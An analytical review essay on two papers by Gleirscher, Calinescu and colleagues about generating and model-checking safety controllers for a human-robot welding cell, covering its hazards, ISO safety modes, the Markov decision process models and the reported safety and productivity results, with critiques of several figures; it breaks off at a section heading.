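# Gleirscher and Calinescu on verified safety controllers for collaborative robots

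## The welding cell and the problem the two papers address

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot that shares a workspace with people. Its safety depends partly on a safety controller, which is software that detects dangerous situations, makes the work area safer when one arises, and lets work resume afterwards. Mario Gleirscher and Radu Calinescu developed a way to generate such controllers from a mathematical model of the workplace and check them against that model. They presented the method in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) at a conference on complex computer systems, while both worked at the University of York. For the journal version, *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), they and six co-authors turned a generated controller into running code and tested it in a simulator. The team of eight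 came from York, Sheffield and Bremen.

Both papers belong to the project CSI: Cobot, short for Confident Safety Integration for Cobots. James Law of Sheffield, one of the eight authors, led the project, and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York run, funded it. According to the University of York's *Digital twins for safety*, manufacturers before the project wanted robots to work alongside people but did not know how to arrange this safely, so they put the robots in cages and lost the benefit. The controllers in the two papers are sets of rules and do not learn, although another strand of the project used machine learning to detect people in camera images.

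### The cell and its sensors

The working example is a real production cell at an unnamed UK company. It holds a stationary robot arm, a spot welder and a workbench with two receptacles where the operator and robot exchange parts. The arm takes a workpiece from the left receptacle, carries it to the welder, and puts the finished piece in the right receptacle. The operator works on the other side of the bench and can also walk into the cell.

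The cell has two sensors, chosen through an earlier safety analysis. A range finder sweeps a laser beam across the floor and measures how far the nearest person or object is from the welder. It distinguishes two distances, the farther indicating that somebody is in the cell and the nearer that somebody is at the welding spot. A light barrier across the workbench detects an arm or other object reaching over while the robot or the welder is active. The University of Sheffield built a laboratory replica of the cell with a Microsoft Kinect camera in place of the two industrial sensors, but testing later moved to simulation because of pandemic restrictions.

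The simplest controller for such a cell stops everything whenever a sensor fires. This keeps the robot from hitting anyone and the welder from throwing sparks, as long as the sensors work and the stop comes in time. But the operator has to reach across the bench as part of the job. Collecting a finished part while the arm is busy at the welder, well out of reach, would halt the weld unnecessarily, and after a full shutdown somebody has to reset the cell before work continues. Gleirscher and colleagues say frequent conservative shutdowns and crude emergency stops are much of the reason cobots are of limited use today. They also cite a 2016 estimate that safe human-robot interaction could save US manufacturers $7.3 billion, but that estimate is industry-wide and does not show what stops cost in this cell.

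### Three accidents and four ways into them

The safety analysis in the papers lists seven critical events, three of which are accidents. In RC the robot arm collides harshly with the operator, in RT it merely touches the operator, and in WS welding sparks burn the operator's skin. The robot must avoid both kinds of contact, but the welding process need only reduce injuries from sparks.

Gleirscher and Calinescu call the other four events latent causes, situations in which an accident has become possible but there is still time to prevent it. Each combines where the operator is with what the machinery is doing. Software can ask the operator to leave but cannot move them, so the required responses act mostly on the machinery.

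| Code | Situation | Required response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRW | Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | A suitable mitigation, for example a safety-rated monitored stop | Operator has left the workbench |
| HW | Operator enters the workbench while the robot is away from it | If the robot brings a workpiece to the bench, it switches to power and force limiting | Operator has left the workbench |
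| HS | Operator has entered the safeguarded area while the robot or the welder is active | Welder off, robot to speed and separation monitoring, notice to the operator to leave | Operator has left |
| HC | Operator is close to the welding spot while the robot is working and the welder is active | Welder off, robot to safety-rated monitored stop | Operator has left, followed by a reset procedure |

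The robot slows down when somebody steps into the cell (HS) and stops only if they go on to the welding spot (HC). Every row also includes a way to resume work, which a plain emergency stop lacks.

The table follows the 2022 article, and some entries differ from those of 2020. For HS, the earlier paper let work resume only once the operator had left and acknowledged a notification, whereas the later one requires a notice to leave and no acknowledgement. For HRW, Gleirscher and Calinescu prescribed a monitored stop in 2020, but the 2022 entry allows any appropriate mitigation and gives the monitored stop as an example. The looser wording matters because the method needs several permissible responses to choose among, and according to the 2022 article, the requirements in the table are generalised to provide them. The analysis is partial, according to the same article, and the method's guarantees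 cover only these seven events, not hazards missing from the list.

### The safety modes and the 2025 standard

The modes named in the table come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on cobots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A *safety-rated monitored stop* keeps the robot still while a person is active in the shared space, but leaves the power on so that work can resume quickly. In *hand-guided operation*, the arm compensates for its own weight and otherwise moves only where a person pushes it. *Speed and separation monitoring* continuously adapts the robot's speed to its distance from the operator. *Power and force limiting* allows for possible contact and caps how hard the robot can strike, with different limits for different parts of the body.

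ISO has since revised ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, and no longer lists the four modes together. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions. The part of the 2011 edition on complete robot systems listed all four modes in one brief section without detail on how to implement them, a gap that ISO/TS 15066 filled. Part 1 of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists only three capabilities for collaborative applications: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The nearest counterpart to the old monitored stop is "monitored standstill", which is now one of the general safety functions. Part 2, which covers whole applications and cells and is published by the British Standards Institution as *Robotics — Safety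 requirements* (2025), follows the same division.

Hartmann and colleagues describe the old specification as fully absorbed into Part 2, but according to ISO's introduction, Part 2 incorporates most of the specification's requirements.

The consequences for the welding cell look modest. An engineer who repeated the analysis today would justify the stop in HRW and HC as a safety function, no longer as a collaborative mode. The response to HS would have to meet a minimum distance between person and robot, set by a formula that Hartmann and colleagues report is now binding. HW would require measurements of contact force and pressure, which they describe as a new obligation. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. That fits the two papers rather well, since their model covers the operator, the welder and the bench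 as well as the arm.

### Choices, chances and model checking

To compare possible controllers, the papers model the cell as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which some steps are open choices and others happen with given probabilities. An MDP consists of a set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of actions A, a function δ that assigns to each state and available action a probability distribution over the next states, and a labelling L that marks, for example, which states count as a mishap. A policy π picks an action in each state. The papers use only policies that are deterministic (one action per state, with certainty) and memoryless (the pick depends on the current state and not on how the cell got there). Fixing a policy removes the open choices and leaves a purely probabilistic model, a Markov chain.

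In a toy version of the cell, the operator walks up to the welder during a weld with probability 0.1, the range finder misses them with probability 0.05, and an approach that the controller does not handle causes injury with probability 0.2. Gleirscher and Calinescu use these three figures in their own model, but say such numbers are best guesses because they had no industrial data. The toy version simplifies their model by treating entry into the cell and arrival at the welder as one event and assuming that a stop always comes in time.

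The controller has only one choice, whether to stop or carry on when the range finder detects the operator, so there are two policies. If it carries on, the chance of an injury in one weld is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If it stops, injuries happen only when the sensor fails, with probability 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. Stopping makes an injury twenty times less likely but interrupts 9.5% of welds (0.1 × 0.95). A third action, such as slowing down, would add a third policy with its own balance of injuries and interruptions. With many states and several actions in each, the number of policies grows quickly, and these policies form the design space that the authors search.

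Probabilistic model checking automates the calculation just done by hand and applies it to every reachable state. The engineer writes a property in a formal logic, for instance P>0.99 [G ¬mishap], which means that with probability above 0.99 no mishap ever occurs. The stopping policy satisfies this property (0.999), but the other policy does not (0.98). Simulation offers weaker evidence on rare events, because a run of 100 simulated welds under the stopping policy would contain no injury about nine times in ten. But the exhaustive calculation covers only the model, so a wrong guess at the sensor's failure rate produces a wrong probability of mishap.

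In the full model, a policy also fixes the operator's open choices, along with the controller's. A guarantee for a policy therefore assumes that the operator behaves as that policy prescribes. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge this dependence and defend it by pointing out that trained workers make mistakes but do not act maliciously.

### The questions and the claim to be first

The 2020 paper set out three questions that an engineer would want answered. Which controller makes incidents least likely when people and sensors make errors? Which design keeps the cell safe while disrupting the operator least and producing the most? Does the chosen controller handle a detected hazard and return the cell to a useful safe state? In 2022, Gleirscher and colleagues added a fourth question, whether the software built from that controller behaves as intended.

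Most of the new work addresses the fourth question. The 2020 paper produced a policy, a mathematical object that no robot could run. The 2022 article added a translation of the policy into executable code and tests of that code in a digital twin, a software counterpart of the cell. It also added a more detailed description of how a hazard unfolds, more properties to check, and a second search tool for combinations of requirements that the first could not handle. The preprint called the digital twin tests "validation". Gleirscher and colleagues changed the word to "testing" in the abstract of the published article, a more modest and better term because the controller had been tried only with simulated operators.

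In 2020 Gleirscher and Calinescu described their method as, to the best of their knowledge, the first end-to-end approach to synthesising controllers for multiple risks in human-robot manufacturing. "End-to-end" was generous, because the method did not yet produce a program. In 2022 Gleirscher and colleagues extended the claim, with the same qualification, to "synthesising and deploying" such controllers. The term is better justified here, if one accepts a simulator as the place of deployment.

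Gleirscher and Calinescu describe the most similar methods as each doing part of this. Askarpour and colleagues (2016) described a robot cell's actions, and the conditions that must always hold, in temporal logic and used an automatic solver to search for violations. In their method, a violation pauses the cell. Gleirscher and Calinescu's method produces a controller that can choose among several responses, while the earlier one produces counterexamples for repairing a model. Later work from Askarpour's group narrowed this gap by grading the severity of a hazard and letting a controller trigger safety measures above a threshold. That group also modelled operator error in more detail, and Gleirscher and colleagues name its severity model as an inspiration for their future work.

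Orlandini and colleagues (2013) and Bersani and colleagues (2020) treat control as a timed game between the robot and its surroundings. A program looks for a strategy that reaches the goal and avoids unsafe states whatever the surroundings do within the rules of the game. This addresses the catch about the operator's choices and, unlike the MDP, treats time as continuous. Gleirscher and colleagues concede both advantages and plan to move towards games. They argue that their own method has more efficient algorithms, guides the engineer more closely, and makes it easier to handle several hazards at once, including the separate steps for getting back to work. Bersani and colleagues had already run their controllers on a Turtlebot, a low-cost robot platform, so the claim to be first holds, if at all, only for the combination of several risks, a manufacturing cell, and one chain of tools from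 hazard list to running code.

Later in 2022, Stefanakos, Calinescu, Douthwaite and two co-authors used probabilistic model checking to synthesise a controller for a mobile cobot that carries out a machining process beside an operator in a prototype cell (*Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*). This suggests that the general approach carries over to a different robot and a different job. The follow-up cannot settle who was first, because Calinescu, Douthwaite and others who wrote it also wrote the welding-cell article.

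## How a controller is generated and checked

An engineer models the cell by hand and describes each hazard and the permissible responses to it in a short script. Software then turns the script into model code, searches the resulting design space for a good controller, and checks that controller against a list of requirements. Both papers explain these steps mainly through HC, the hazard of an operator being close to the active welder.

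### Commands for the machines and the operator

The model uses the input language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. In this language, a model is a list of guarded commands of the form

[action] condition → update

The action can happen only in a state where the condition holds, and the update then changes the state. An update can have several outcomes, each with its own probability. The description of the state is coarse. The operator and the robot arm can each be in one of four places (in front of the workbench, on it, in the cell, or at the welding spot), and the range finder can read far, near or close.

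One command in Gleirscher and Calinescu's model moves the arm to the workbench. It can run only when the robot is exchanging workpieces, the arm is elsewhere and has a piece to deliver or collect, and the safety mode is normal, speed and separation monitoring, or power and force limiting. During a monitored stop, the command cannot run, so the arm stays where it is. The model has no variables for speed or force, so a safety mode that slows the robot affects only which actions the robot may take and how the engineer scores them for risk and productivity.

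Each risky action by the operator needs two commands, one for the decision and one for the movement. The three probabilities from the toy cell apply here. When the operator should stay out because the machines are active, the decision command still produces an intention to enter 10% of the time, and that intention enables the movement. The range finder has a 5% chance of missing the operator walking in, and there is a 20% chance of a mishap if HC goes undetected or the controller does not respond in time.

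The product of the three probabilities is 0.001 for the path on which all three go wrong. This figure is an illustration, not a result from either paper, because the full model also includes the late responses and the separate step to the welding spot that the toy cell left out.

In *YAP*, Gleirscher (2020) used different guesses for the same cell, putting wrongful entry at 20% and the mishap at 5%, but again assumed that the sensor fails 5% of the time. Those figures would halve the product of the probabilities. He also left out machinery faults, so the robot in that model always carries out the controller's commands.

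### The phases of HC

A risk factor is a small state machine that records how far a hazard has developed. In its basic form it has four phases: inactive, active, mitigated and mishap. Gleirscher and colleagues divided these more finely in 2022, so that the model could represent each step of the controller's response separately. If the controller responds to HC with a monitored stop, the sequence runs as follows:

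1. The range finder reads "close" during welding, and HC becomes active.
2. The controller changes the safety mode from normal to monitored stop.
3. It changes the welder's activity from welding to idle.
4. It turns on a visual notice asking the operator to leave, and waits.
5. The operator leaves the safeguarded area, and HC becomes mitigated.
6. The controller turns off the notice, relaxes the safety mode and restarts work, and HC becomes inactive again.

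Each step corresponds to one or more guarded commands. The condition for step 2 is that HC is active, the monitored stop is the selected response and the current mode is normal. The update sets the new mode and moves HC to its next phase. A mishap can end the sequence early, for example if the response comes too late.

The engineer can also state how hazards depend on each other. HC requires HS, because the operator has to enter the cell before reaching the welder. HC and HRW exclude each other, because the cell has only one operator, who cannot be at the welder and the workbench at once. Each of the three hazards can be inactive, active or mitigated, which would give 27 combinations if they were independent. The exclusion reduces these to 15, which makes the model smaller but limits it to cells with one operator.

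Writing all these commands by hand would be slow and error-prone, so Gleirscher's tool YAP ("YAP Against Perils") generates them from the script. The engineer puts placeholders in the hand-written model of the cell, and YAP replaces them with the controller's commands, the scores for comparing controllers and some shorthand definitions. It also writes two lists of properties for PRISM to check, one for the whole design space and one for the selected policy. Gleirscher notes that the engineer still needs substantial knowledge of the cell model to write a script that fits it.

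### The responses to HC and the risk gradient

In the preprint of the 2022 article, Gleirscher and colleagues give the controller three possible responses to HC:

- an emergency stop, which turns off the robot and the welder
- a monitored stop, which leaves both idle
- hand-guided welding

All three include a notice telling the operator to leave. Once the operator has left, the controller can either have the robot exchange the workpiece and start over or, if the piece is unfinished, continue the interrupted weld.

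The hazard table requires the controller to switch the welder off. The script for the hand-guided welding response changes the safety mode but not the activity, so it does not stop the welding. Here Gleirscher and colleagues seem to have generalised the table's requirements rather far.

The script also contains hand-set scores for the responses. The emergency stop gets 9 for disrupting production, 5 for nuisance to the operator and 5.5 for effort, such as wear and energy. The monitored stop gets 7.5, 6 and 6.5, so it disrupts production less but is worse on nuisance and effort. The nuisance score also depends on how loud or bright the alarm is, which the search for a controller can vary.

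Before any search begins, YAP has to make sure that a response to one hazard does not make the cell more dangerous. It uses a *risk gradient*, a table of scores for changing from one activity or safety mode to another. A positive score means that the change reduces risk. Going from welding to off scores +5, from welding to idle +4, and from welding to exchanging workpieces +2. The reverse changes have the same scores with a minus sign. For mitigations the rule is

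new setting = target, if the score for current → target is at least 0; otherwise the current setting

A mitigation may therefore switch the cell from welding to off, but not from off to welding, which scores −5. The rule matters most when hazards overlap. Suppose the cell is already at a full stop because of another hazard, and the selected response to HC is a monitored stop. Switching to the monitored stop would score −1, so the controller leaves the cell fully stopped.

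Resumptions have to raise the risk again, since work is more dangerous than standing still. For each resumption, the 2022 method searches for the most permissive combination of activity and safety mode that is still acceptable given all the hazards that are active or in recovery. In one generated command, the controller finishes handling HC while HS and HRW are still recovering, and it switches to power and force limiting instead of going straight back to normal.

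For mitigations, only the sign of a score counts, so the engineer must rank the modes correctly by danger but does not need exact numbers. The published scores rank normal operation as the riskiest mode, followed by speed and separation monitoring, then hand guidance and force limiting on the same level, then the monitored stop and finally the full stop. Such a ranking is a sensible way to use expert judgement where data are missing. But YAP applies it while generating the code, so if the engineer gets the order wrong, YAP can discard a useful response before PRISM calculates any probabilities.

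### Selecting a controller

To compare the remaining controllers, the model adds up scores as the cell runs. In the 2020 model, every welding step taken while HC is present adds 10 to the risk total for HC, and every move of the arm to the welder adds 5. Other totals record productivity, nuisance and effort. Risk totals are useful for ranking controllers, but they are not probabilities of injury.

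In 2020 Gleirscher and Calinescu used PRISM to search the Markov decision process for policies on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other policy beats on one goal without doing worse on another. PRISM could not combine several goals with all the constraints in a single query, so they ran it again to check further properties of a selected policy.

This first model also had a timing problem. When the conditions for several commands held at once, any of them could come next, so the robot could keep working even when the controller was ready to respond. In one policy that Gleirscher and Calinescu print, the range finder detects the operator at the welder, but the arm and the welder complete another work step before the controller acts. They addressed this by favouring policies that used the controller heavily, which tended to make it react earlier but did not guarantee that it would act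 first.

The 2022 model solves this more cleanly by having the controller and the rest of the cell take turns by passing a token. After each physical action by the operator, the robot or the welder, the token goes to the controller, which can intervene or do nothing before passing it to the next actor. Every actor gets a turn in each round. The robot can no longer start a welding step before the controller has had its turn, but only because the model is built that way. In a real cell, the controller has to be fast enough to react between one action and the next.

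Gleirscher and colleagues also turned the Markov decision process into a parametric Markov chain. One parameter selects the response to HC, another selects the way of resuming, and others can set details such as the intensity of the alarm. Each set of parameter values gives one controller. The remaining choices, made by the operator and the machines, become random, so the search can no longer make the operator behave conveniently, as it could in 2020.

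The search itself uses EvoChecker, a tool that Calinescu helped develop. It works by evolution: it tries out many sets of parameter values, uses probabilistic model checking to evaluate each one, and builds new candidates from those that did well. For the welding cell it had three objectives over a fixed period:

- maximise productivity divided by the sum of disruption and effort
- minimise nuisance to the operator
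- minimise total risk, with a separate weight for each hazard

It also had to rule out controllers under which the cell could get stuck before the end of a production cycle. The output is again a Pareto front, from which the engineer picks a controller. The first objective divides productivity by disruption and effort, so a controller can score well on it either by producing more or by intervening with less disruption and effort.

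Each candidate is evaluated over every reachable state of the model, but an evolutionary search does not usually try every candidate. It can find very good controllers without proving that none is better. "Optimal" in the title of the 2022 article is therefore best read as the best controller the search found, judged by scores the engineer set.

### What "verified" means

Gleirscher and colleagues call a controller verified when the model containing it satisfies a list of stated properties. In the formulas below, A means "on every path", G "always", F "eventually" and U "until". The symbol ζ stands for the sensor's report of the hazard, and p is a threshold the engineer sets.

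| Property, applied to HC | In words |
|---|---|
| A G (ζ ∧ inactive → A (ζ U active)) | Whenever the sensor reports the hazard and HC is inactive, the report lasts until the controller has registered HC. |
| A G (active → P>p [F mitigated]) ∧ A G (mitigated → P>p [F inactive]) | Once HC is active, the cell reaches the mitigated phase with probability above p. From there it returns to the inactive phase with probability above p. |
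| A G (active → P>p [F final]) | After HC has occurred, the cell still finishes its production cycle with probability above p. |

Other checks test the model instead of the controller. A production cycle must be able to finish, and HC must be possible but not inevitable. If the simulated operator could never reach the welder, every controller would pass all three tests in the table, because there would be no hazard to handle.

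The first property depends on what the sensor reports, not on where the operator is. The model has one formula that is true when the operator is at the welding spot during a weld, and another that is true when the range finder reads "close". Gleirscher and colleagues point out in a note that the property has to use the second formula, which is reasonable because a controller cannot respond to something it has no information about. But the property still holds when the range finder misses an operator standing next to a live welder. Only other properties, such as a limit on the overall probability of a mishap, account for that danger.

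The wording of the detection property also changed between the papers. Gleirscher and Calinescu's 2020 formula has "eventually" where the 2022 version has "always". The model starts with everything switched off and no hazard detected, so the statement "if the sensor reports the hazard, the controller registers it next" is trivially true in that state. The 2020 formula would therefore hold even for a controller that never reacted to anything. This may be only a slip in the table of properties, but the 2022 version is the one to rely on.

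The code that Gleirscher prints has a related gap in how it handles the return to work. Its test for whether the operator has left the cell uses the operator's actual location, not a sensor reading, so the model leaves out the case where a sensor wrongly reports an empty cell and the controller restarts the welder. If the 2022 model keeps this definition, its guarantees cover a sensor that misses someone entering but not one that loses track of someone still inside.

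If no controller in the design space meets all the constraints, EvoChecker relaxes them and returns a solution to the easier problem. An engineer who did not notice could end up with a controller that misses the required safety threshold. Gleirscher and colleagues list this among the threats to the validity of their work. They say the engineer must then redefine the design space to include controllers that meet the hard safety constraints. In practice, that might mean adding a stricter response to one of the hazards. This remedy is sound, but it relies on somebody checking the selected controller against the original constraints.

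### Expertise and abstraction

In *Verification of deciding requirements*, published by the University of York, Gleirscher and Calinescu give practical guidance to engineers who want to use the method. They say the method requires experience in probabilistic model checking and in describing a workplace in the tools' languages. A factory may have a list of hazards and a good safety engineer but lack this experience.

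According to the guidance, strong abstraction is also necessary to keep the model small, because exhaustive checking works only for reasonably small models. For example, the model has only four locations for the operator, which are enough to tell HS from HC but not to show whether the operator is walking towards the welder or how far a hand is from the arm. The resulting controller is just as abstract. It is a set of rules of the form "if X then Y", and an engineer still has to connect X to real sensor signals and Y to real commands, although software can do part of this.

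The guidance assumes that the sensors reliably supply the information the controller needs, that the operator behaves within reasonable limits, and that the machinery carries out commands accurately, for instance by reacting to a stop signal within milliseconds. The assumption about sensors is stricter than the model of HC, in which the range finder can miss one entry in twenty. For a real cell, the engineer would have to justify both the failure rate in the model and the reliability of everything assumed to be perfect in it.

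The modelling takes work even for specialists. If the model contains a loop that the cell can repeat forever, the total scores grow without limit and PRISM cannot compare them. PRISM helps to find such loops, but Gleirscher and Calinescu say that removing them from large models is laborious and sometimes requires intricate revisions. YAP can draw a selected policy as a graph, which Gleirscher says is useful for debugging up to about 1,000 states.

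## What the model calculations showed

In 2020 Gleirscher and Calinescu tested the method by adding critical events to the model of the welding cell one at a time. They began with HC alone, then added HS, the spark accident WS, the workbench hazards HRW and HW, and finally the collisions RT and RC. For each of the seven models, they used PRISM to search for policies and then calculated how safe the cell was under one of the policies it found.

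### Size and running time

The model with HC alone has 322 states. The largest, with six events, has 21,965, and adding the seventh reduces the number slightly to 21,670, probably because it adds constraints. Most of the growth comes from the workbench events HRW, which raises the number of states from 1,088 to 7,675, and HW, which raises it to 21,281. YAP took at most 0.2 seconds to generate the commands, and PRISM's slowest search took 54 seconds on a laptop processor, so an engineer could change the script and repeat the search many times in a day.

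Running time rises faster than size, though. The last model has 67 times as many states as the first, but the slowest of the three kinds of search took about 340 times as long on it. The last two models add RT and RC, which Gleirscher and Calinescu included to demonstrate YAP. The controller has no commands for handling them, so the number of mitigations and resumptions stays at 15, and these two models are a weaker test than their size suggests. All seven models describe one cell with one operator. A second operator would multiply the states, since each position of one person can combine with each position of the other.

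Gleirscher and colleagues reprinted these measurements in 2022 but did not repeat them for EvoChecker, arguing that this would add nothing about scalability. That is doubtful, because EvoChecker's total time depends on the number of candidates it checks as well as the size of the model.

The calculations better support using risk factors to keep large models manageable. The seventh model has 12,079 hazardous states, but only 122 combinations of phases for the seven events. An engineer can reason about these combinations and rule out impossible ones, such as HC together with HRW, so that PRISM doesn't have to check properties in that part of the model.

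### Three searches, three safety records

The papers measure safety as "freedom from accidents". For a single hazardous state s, this is the probability

P from s [¬mishap W safe]

where W stands for "weak until": no mishap happens before the cell reaches a safe state. A run in which the cell stays in danger for ever without a mishap also counts as a success. The papers then report the lowest, mean and highest value over all hazardous states. By their definition, a hazardous state is one in which the controller has at least sensed a critical event. A person whom the range finder has missed therefore does not supply a starting point, and Gleirscher and Calinescu rightly call the result conditional.

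They searched for policies with three different goals:

- *Heavy use*: get as much risk reduction out of the controller as possible, while making it as likely as possible that the cell finishes a workpiece and a maintenance task. This approximates an operator who keeps causing trouble.
- *Productivity*: earn the highest productivity score, with the same condition on finishing. The controller's actions earn nothing here, and accidents cost nothing.
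- *Low burden*: make the best use of the controller in terms of effort and nuisance. PRISM could not minimise these scores, so Gleirscher and Calinescu reversed their meaning and maximised them.

The table gives the lowest and mean percentage freedom from accidents under the policy from each search. The highest value was 100% in every case.

| Events in the model | States | Heavy use | Productivity | Low burden |
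|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC | 322 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| + HS | 930 | 7 / 66 | 0 / 88 | 95 / 98 |
| + WS | 1,088 | 0 / 29 | 0 / 80 | 100 / 100 |
| + HRW | 7,675 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| + HW | 21,281 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 71 | 100 / 100 |
| + RT | 21,965 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| + RC | 21,670 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 72 | 100 / 100 |

The low-burden policies are free of accidents in six of the seven models. The productivity policies have a minimum of 0 in four models, so an accident is certain from at least one hazardous state in each of those four.

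The reason is the timing problem in the 2020 model, where the policy decided whether the controller or the robot went first. In the low-burden search only the controller's actions earn points, so the policy lets the controller go first. Gleirscher and Calinescu defend this as realistic, because a controller is usually much faster than a person. In the other two searches, they explain, rewards for productive work compete with rewards for reducing risk, and the policy may let the robot finish a step while the operator stands next to it. Much of the difference between the columns therefore comes from which one moves first, so it is weak evidence of which safety responses are best.

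The results also fluctuate in ways that the added hazards do not explain. Under heavy use, the minimum rises from 0 to 100% when HRW is added to the model and falls back to 0 when RC is added. One likely cause is that PRISM often found several optimal policies, such as five in the low-burden search on the seventh model, and Gleirscher and Calinescu evaluated only the first one listed to limit the manual work.

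Gleirscher and Calinescu also calculated freedom from accidents for each model before fixing a policy, using PRISM to find the lowest probability that any policy could produce. No policy in the table should have a lower figure than its model does. For the seventh model that lowest probability is 93%, yet two of its three policies have a minimum of 0. These figures cannot both be right if they cover the same states and use the same formula. Gleirscher and Calinescu do not explain the discrepancy, so I would be wary of any single percentage here.

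### Whose choices made the cell safe?

The 100% figure also depends on the operator's choices, which an MDP policy fixes along with the controller's. If the policy could have the operator walk to the welder only when it is idle, the cell would have no welding injuries even with a useless controller.

The low-burden search does not go that far, because it earns points only when the operator triggers the controller. But it can still choose hazards that the controller handles well. The counts of hazardous states suggest how selective the policies are. The seventh model contains 12,079 hazardous states, but the evaluation of its low-burden policy covers only 36, presumably those the cell can still reach once the policy has fixed everyone's behaviour. The 100% is a mean over those 36 states.

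Gleirscher and Calinescu concede that high freedom from accidents does not show that the controller is effective, which would require working out how much of the safety came from the controller and how much from everyone else. They argue in defence that trained workers make mistakes but are not malicious. This answers only part of the objection, because an operator who means no harm can still walk over to the welder at a moment other than the one set by the policy.

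The random operator in the 2022 model removes most of this problem. But the result is an average over all the operator's options, so a rare but dangerous sequence of moves has little effect on it.

A stochastic game, which combines chance with an opponent who chooses the operator's actions, would remove that weakness. In 2020, Gleirscher and Calinescu named game-based methods as a next step, and in 2022 Gleirscher and colleagues still listed stochastic games as future work. They expect games to describe the operator more accurately and less conservatively, and perhaps to allow higher productivity. The productivity gain is not obvious, because a controller that must withstand the worst possible operator will often have to be more cautious than one designed for a random operator.

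### From 87% to 97%

For their main safety result, Gleirscher and colleagues used the improved model with three hazards (HS, HC and HRW) and compared the cell with and without a safety controller.

| | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a controller | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| With a controller | 63% | 97% | 100% |

The mean improves by ten percentage points, but the minimum stays at 63%, so in the worst hazardous state the chance of a mishap is 37% with or without the controller. For a safety engineer, this is at least as important as the better mean. The preprint describes such states as "rather dangerous" but does not identify them. The danger in them may be too far advanced for any response to come in time. If so, the remedy would lie outside the controller, for example in a barrier or an earlier warning.

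In the preprint, Gleirscher and colleagues summarise the change as a 77% reduction in accidents. This matches the fall in the mean probability of an accident from 13% to 3%, but those figures are rounded to whole per cents, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 81%.

The larger difficulty is with the word "accidents", because the figure is a mean over hazardous states that counts every state equally, however often the cell enters it. An accident rate per shift would also depend on how often each state occurs. In an invented cell with two hazardous states, suppose the chance of an accident in state A is 2% with or without a controller, and in state B the controller lowers it from 24% to 4%. The mean falls from 13% to 3%, as in the preprint. But the controller prevents only 48% of accidents if the cell enters A nine times as often as B, and 83% if it enters B nine times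 as often as A.

So the calculation supports only the claim that, once a hazard has arisen in the model, the controller makes a mishap much less likely on average. It doesn't estimate how many injuries the controller would prevent in the factory, and nobody had data on how often operators walk into this cell during a weld.

### What safety costs in productivity

Gleirscher and colleagues also compared controllers by productivity and risk. They returned to the MDP and tried three responses to HC, two to HRW and three to HS, for a total of 18 configurations. They added up the productivity and risk scores over 50 steps, where a step is one move in the model and has no fixed duration.

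The response to HC did not affect either score, so the 18 configurations give only six distinct results. In the table, "stop" means a power shutdown after which a person has to reset the cell.

| Response to HRW | Response to HS | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Power and force limiting | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Stop | Power and force limiting | 46.26 | 49 |
| Stop | Speed and separation monitoring | 48.15 | 59 |
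| Power and force limiting | Power and force limiting | 49.90 | 58 |
| Power and force limiting | Speed and separation monitoring | 51.42 | 68 |
| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive controller scores 51.42, which is 39% higher than the 37.06 scored by the one that always stops. Gleirscher and colleagues round this to 40% in the preprint. Without a controller, the cell scores 64.19, so the most productive controller reduces productivity by 20%. The preprint gives this reduction as "only 25%", but Gleirscher and colleagues seem to have divided the difference of 12.77 by 51.42 instead of 64.19, which gives how much more productive the cell is without a controller. The mistake makes their result look slightly worse than it is.

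The risk score is 291 without a controller and 68 with the riskiest controller, a reduction of 77%. This matches the earlier figure of 77% only by coincidence. Risk scores are sums of hand-set points, so the reduction does not mean 77% fewer accidents.

The second row is probably the most attractive. The robot continues under force limits when it shares the workbench, but stops when somebody enters the cell. This raises productivity by 21% over always stopping and adds only 9 points of risk. The next step up in productivity, from 44.75 to 46.26, is a gain of 3% and adds 40 points of risk. An engineer who accepts that much risk would do better to choose a row further down the table. The row with 48.15 is a poor choice because force limiting at both places is more productive (49.90) and has a slightly lower risk (58 against 59).

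Nearly all of the risk comes from what the robot does after somebody has entered the cell. Every configuration that stops for HS has a risk of 9 or less, and every other one has at least 49. This is somewhat at odds with the hazard analysis, which prescribes speed and separation monitoring for HS. That response has the highest risk scores in the table. Given these scores, a cautious engineer would replace it with a stop, but would lose some of the smooth cooperation that the method is meant to allow.

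HC's lack of any effect is odder, because it means that hand-guided welding, which leaves the welder on, scores the same as an emergency stop. Gleirscher and colleagues report this in one sentence and do not explain it. HC can arise only after HS, so the response to HS may already have dealt with the danger before the operator reached the welder. Whatever the cause, the comparison does not show how best to respond to the hazard that both papers use as their main example.

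Always stopping probably scores zero because of the scoring method, in which risk accumulates when the robot, welder or operator performs an action during a hazard, with a factor for the safety mode. Accidents are still possible with such a controller, because the range finder can miss someone.

Gleirscher and colleagues asked whether their controller causes fewer hard stops than a basic controller that switches everything off when the operator intrudes. They answered with productivity scores and an informal argument about smoother work and shorter cycles. A controller that slows the robot instead of stopping it plausibly causes fewer hard stops, almost by definition. But they did not report a count, although PRISM could have calculated one if the model had assigned a point to each stop. A 39% higher productivity score also does not mean 39% more welded parts, because the score gives points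 for individual robot actions such as moving to the bench.

EvoChecker's results for the improved model show a similar trade-off. They cover 30 steps and use the other productivity measure, which divides output by disruption and effort, so the productivity values, roughly 1.4 to 2.2, are not comparable with those in the table. Two controllers on the Pareto front have minimal risk and low nuisance but low productivity. Four more have low nuisance and middling risk and productivity. Controllers that do best on both nuisance and productivity tend to have high risk. Gleirscher and colleagues leave the choice to the engineer, who can also change the design space and search again if none of these controllers is suitable.

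### How much the guesses matter

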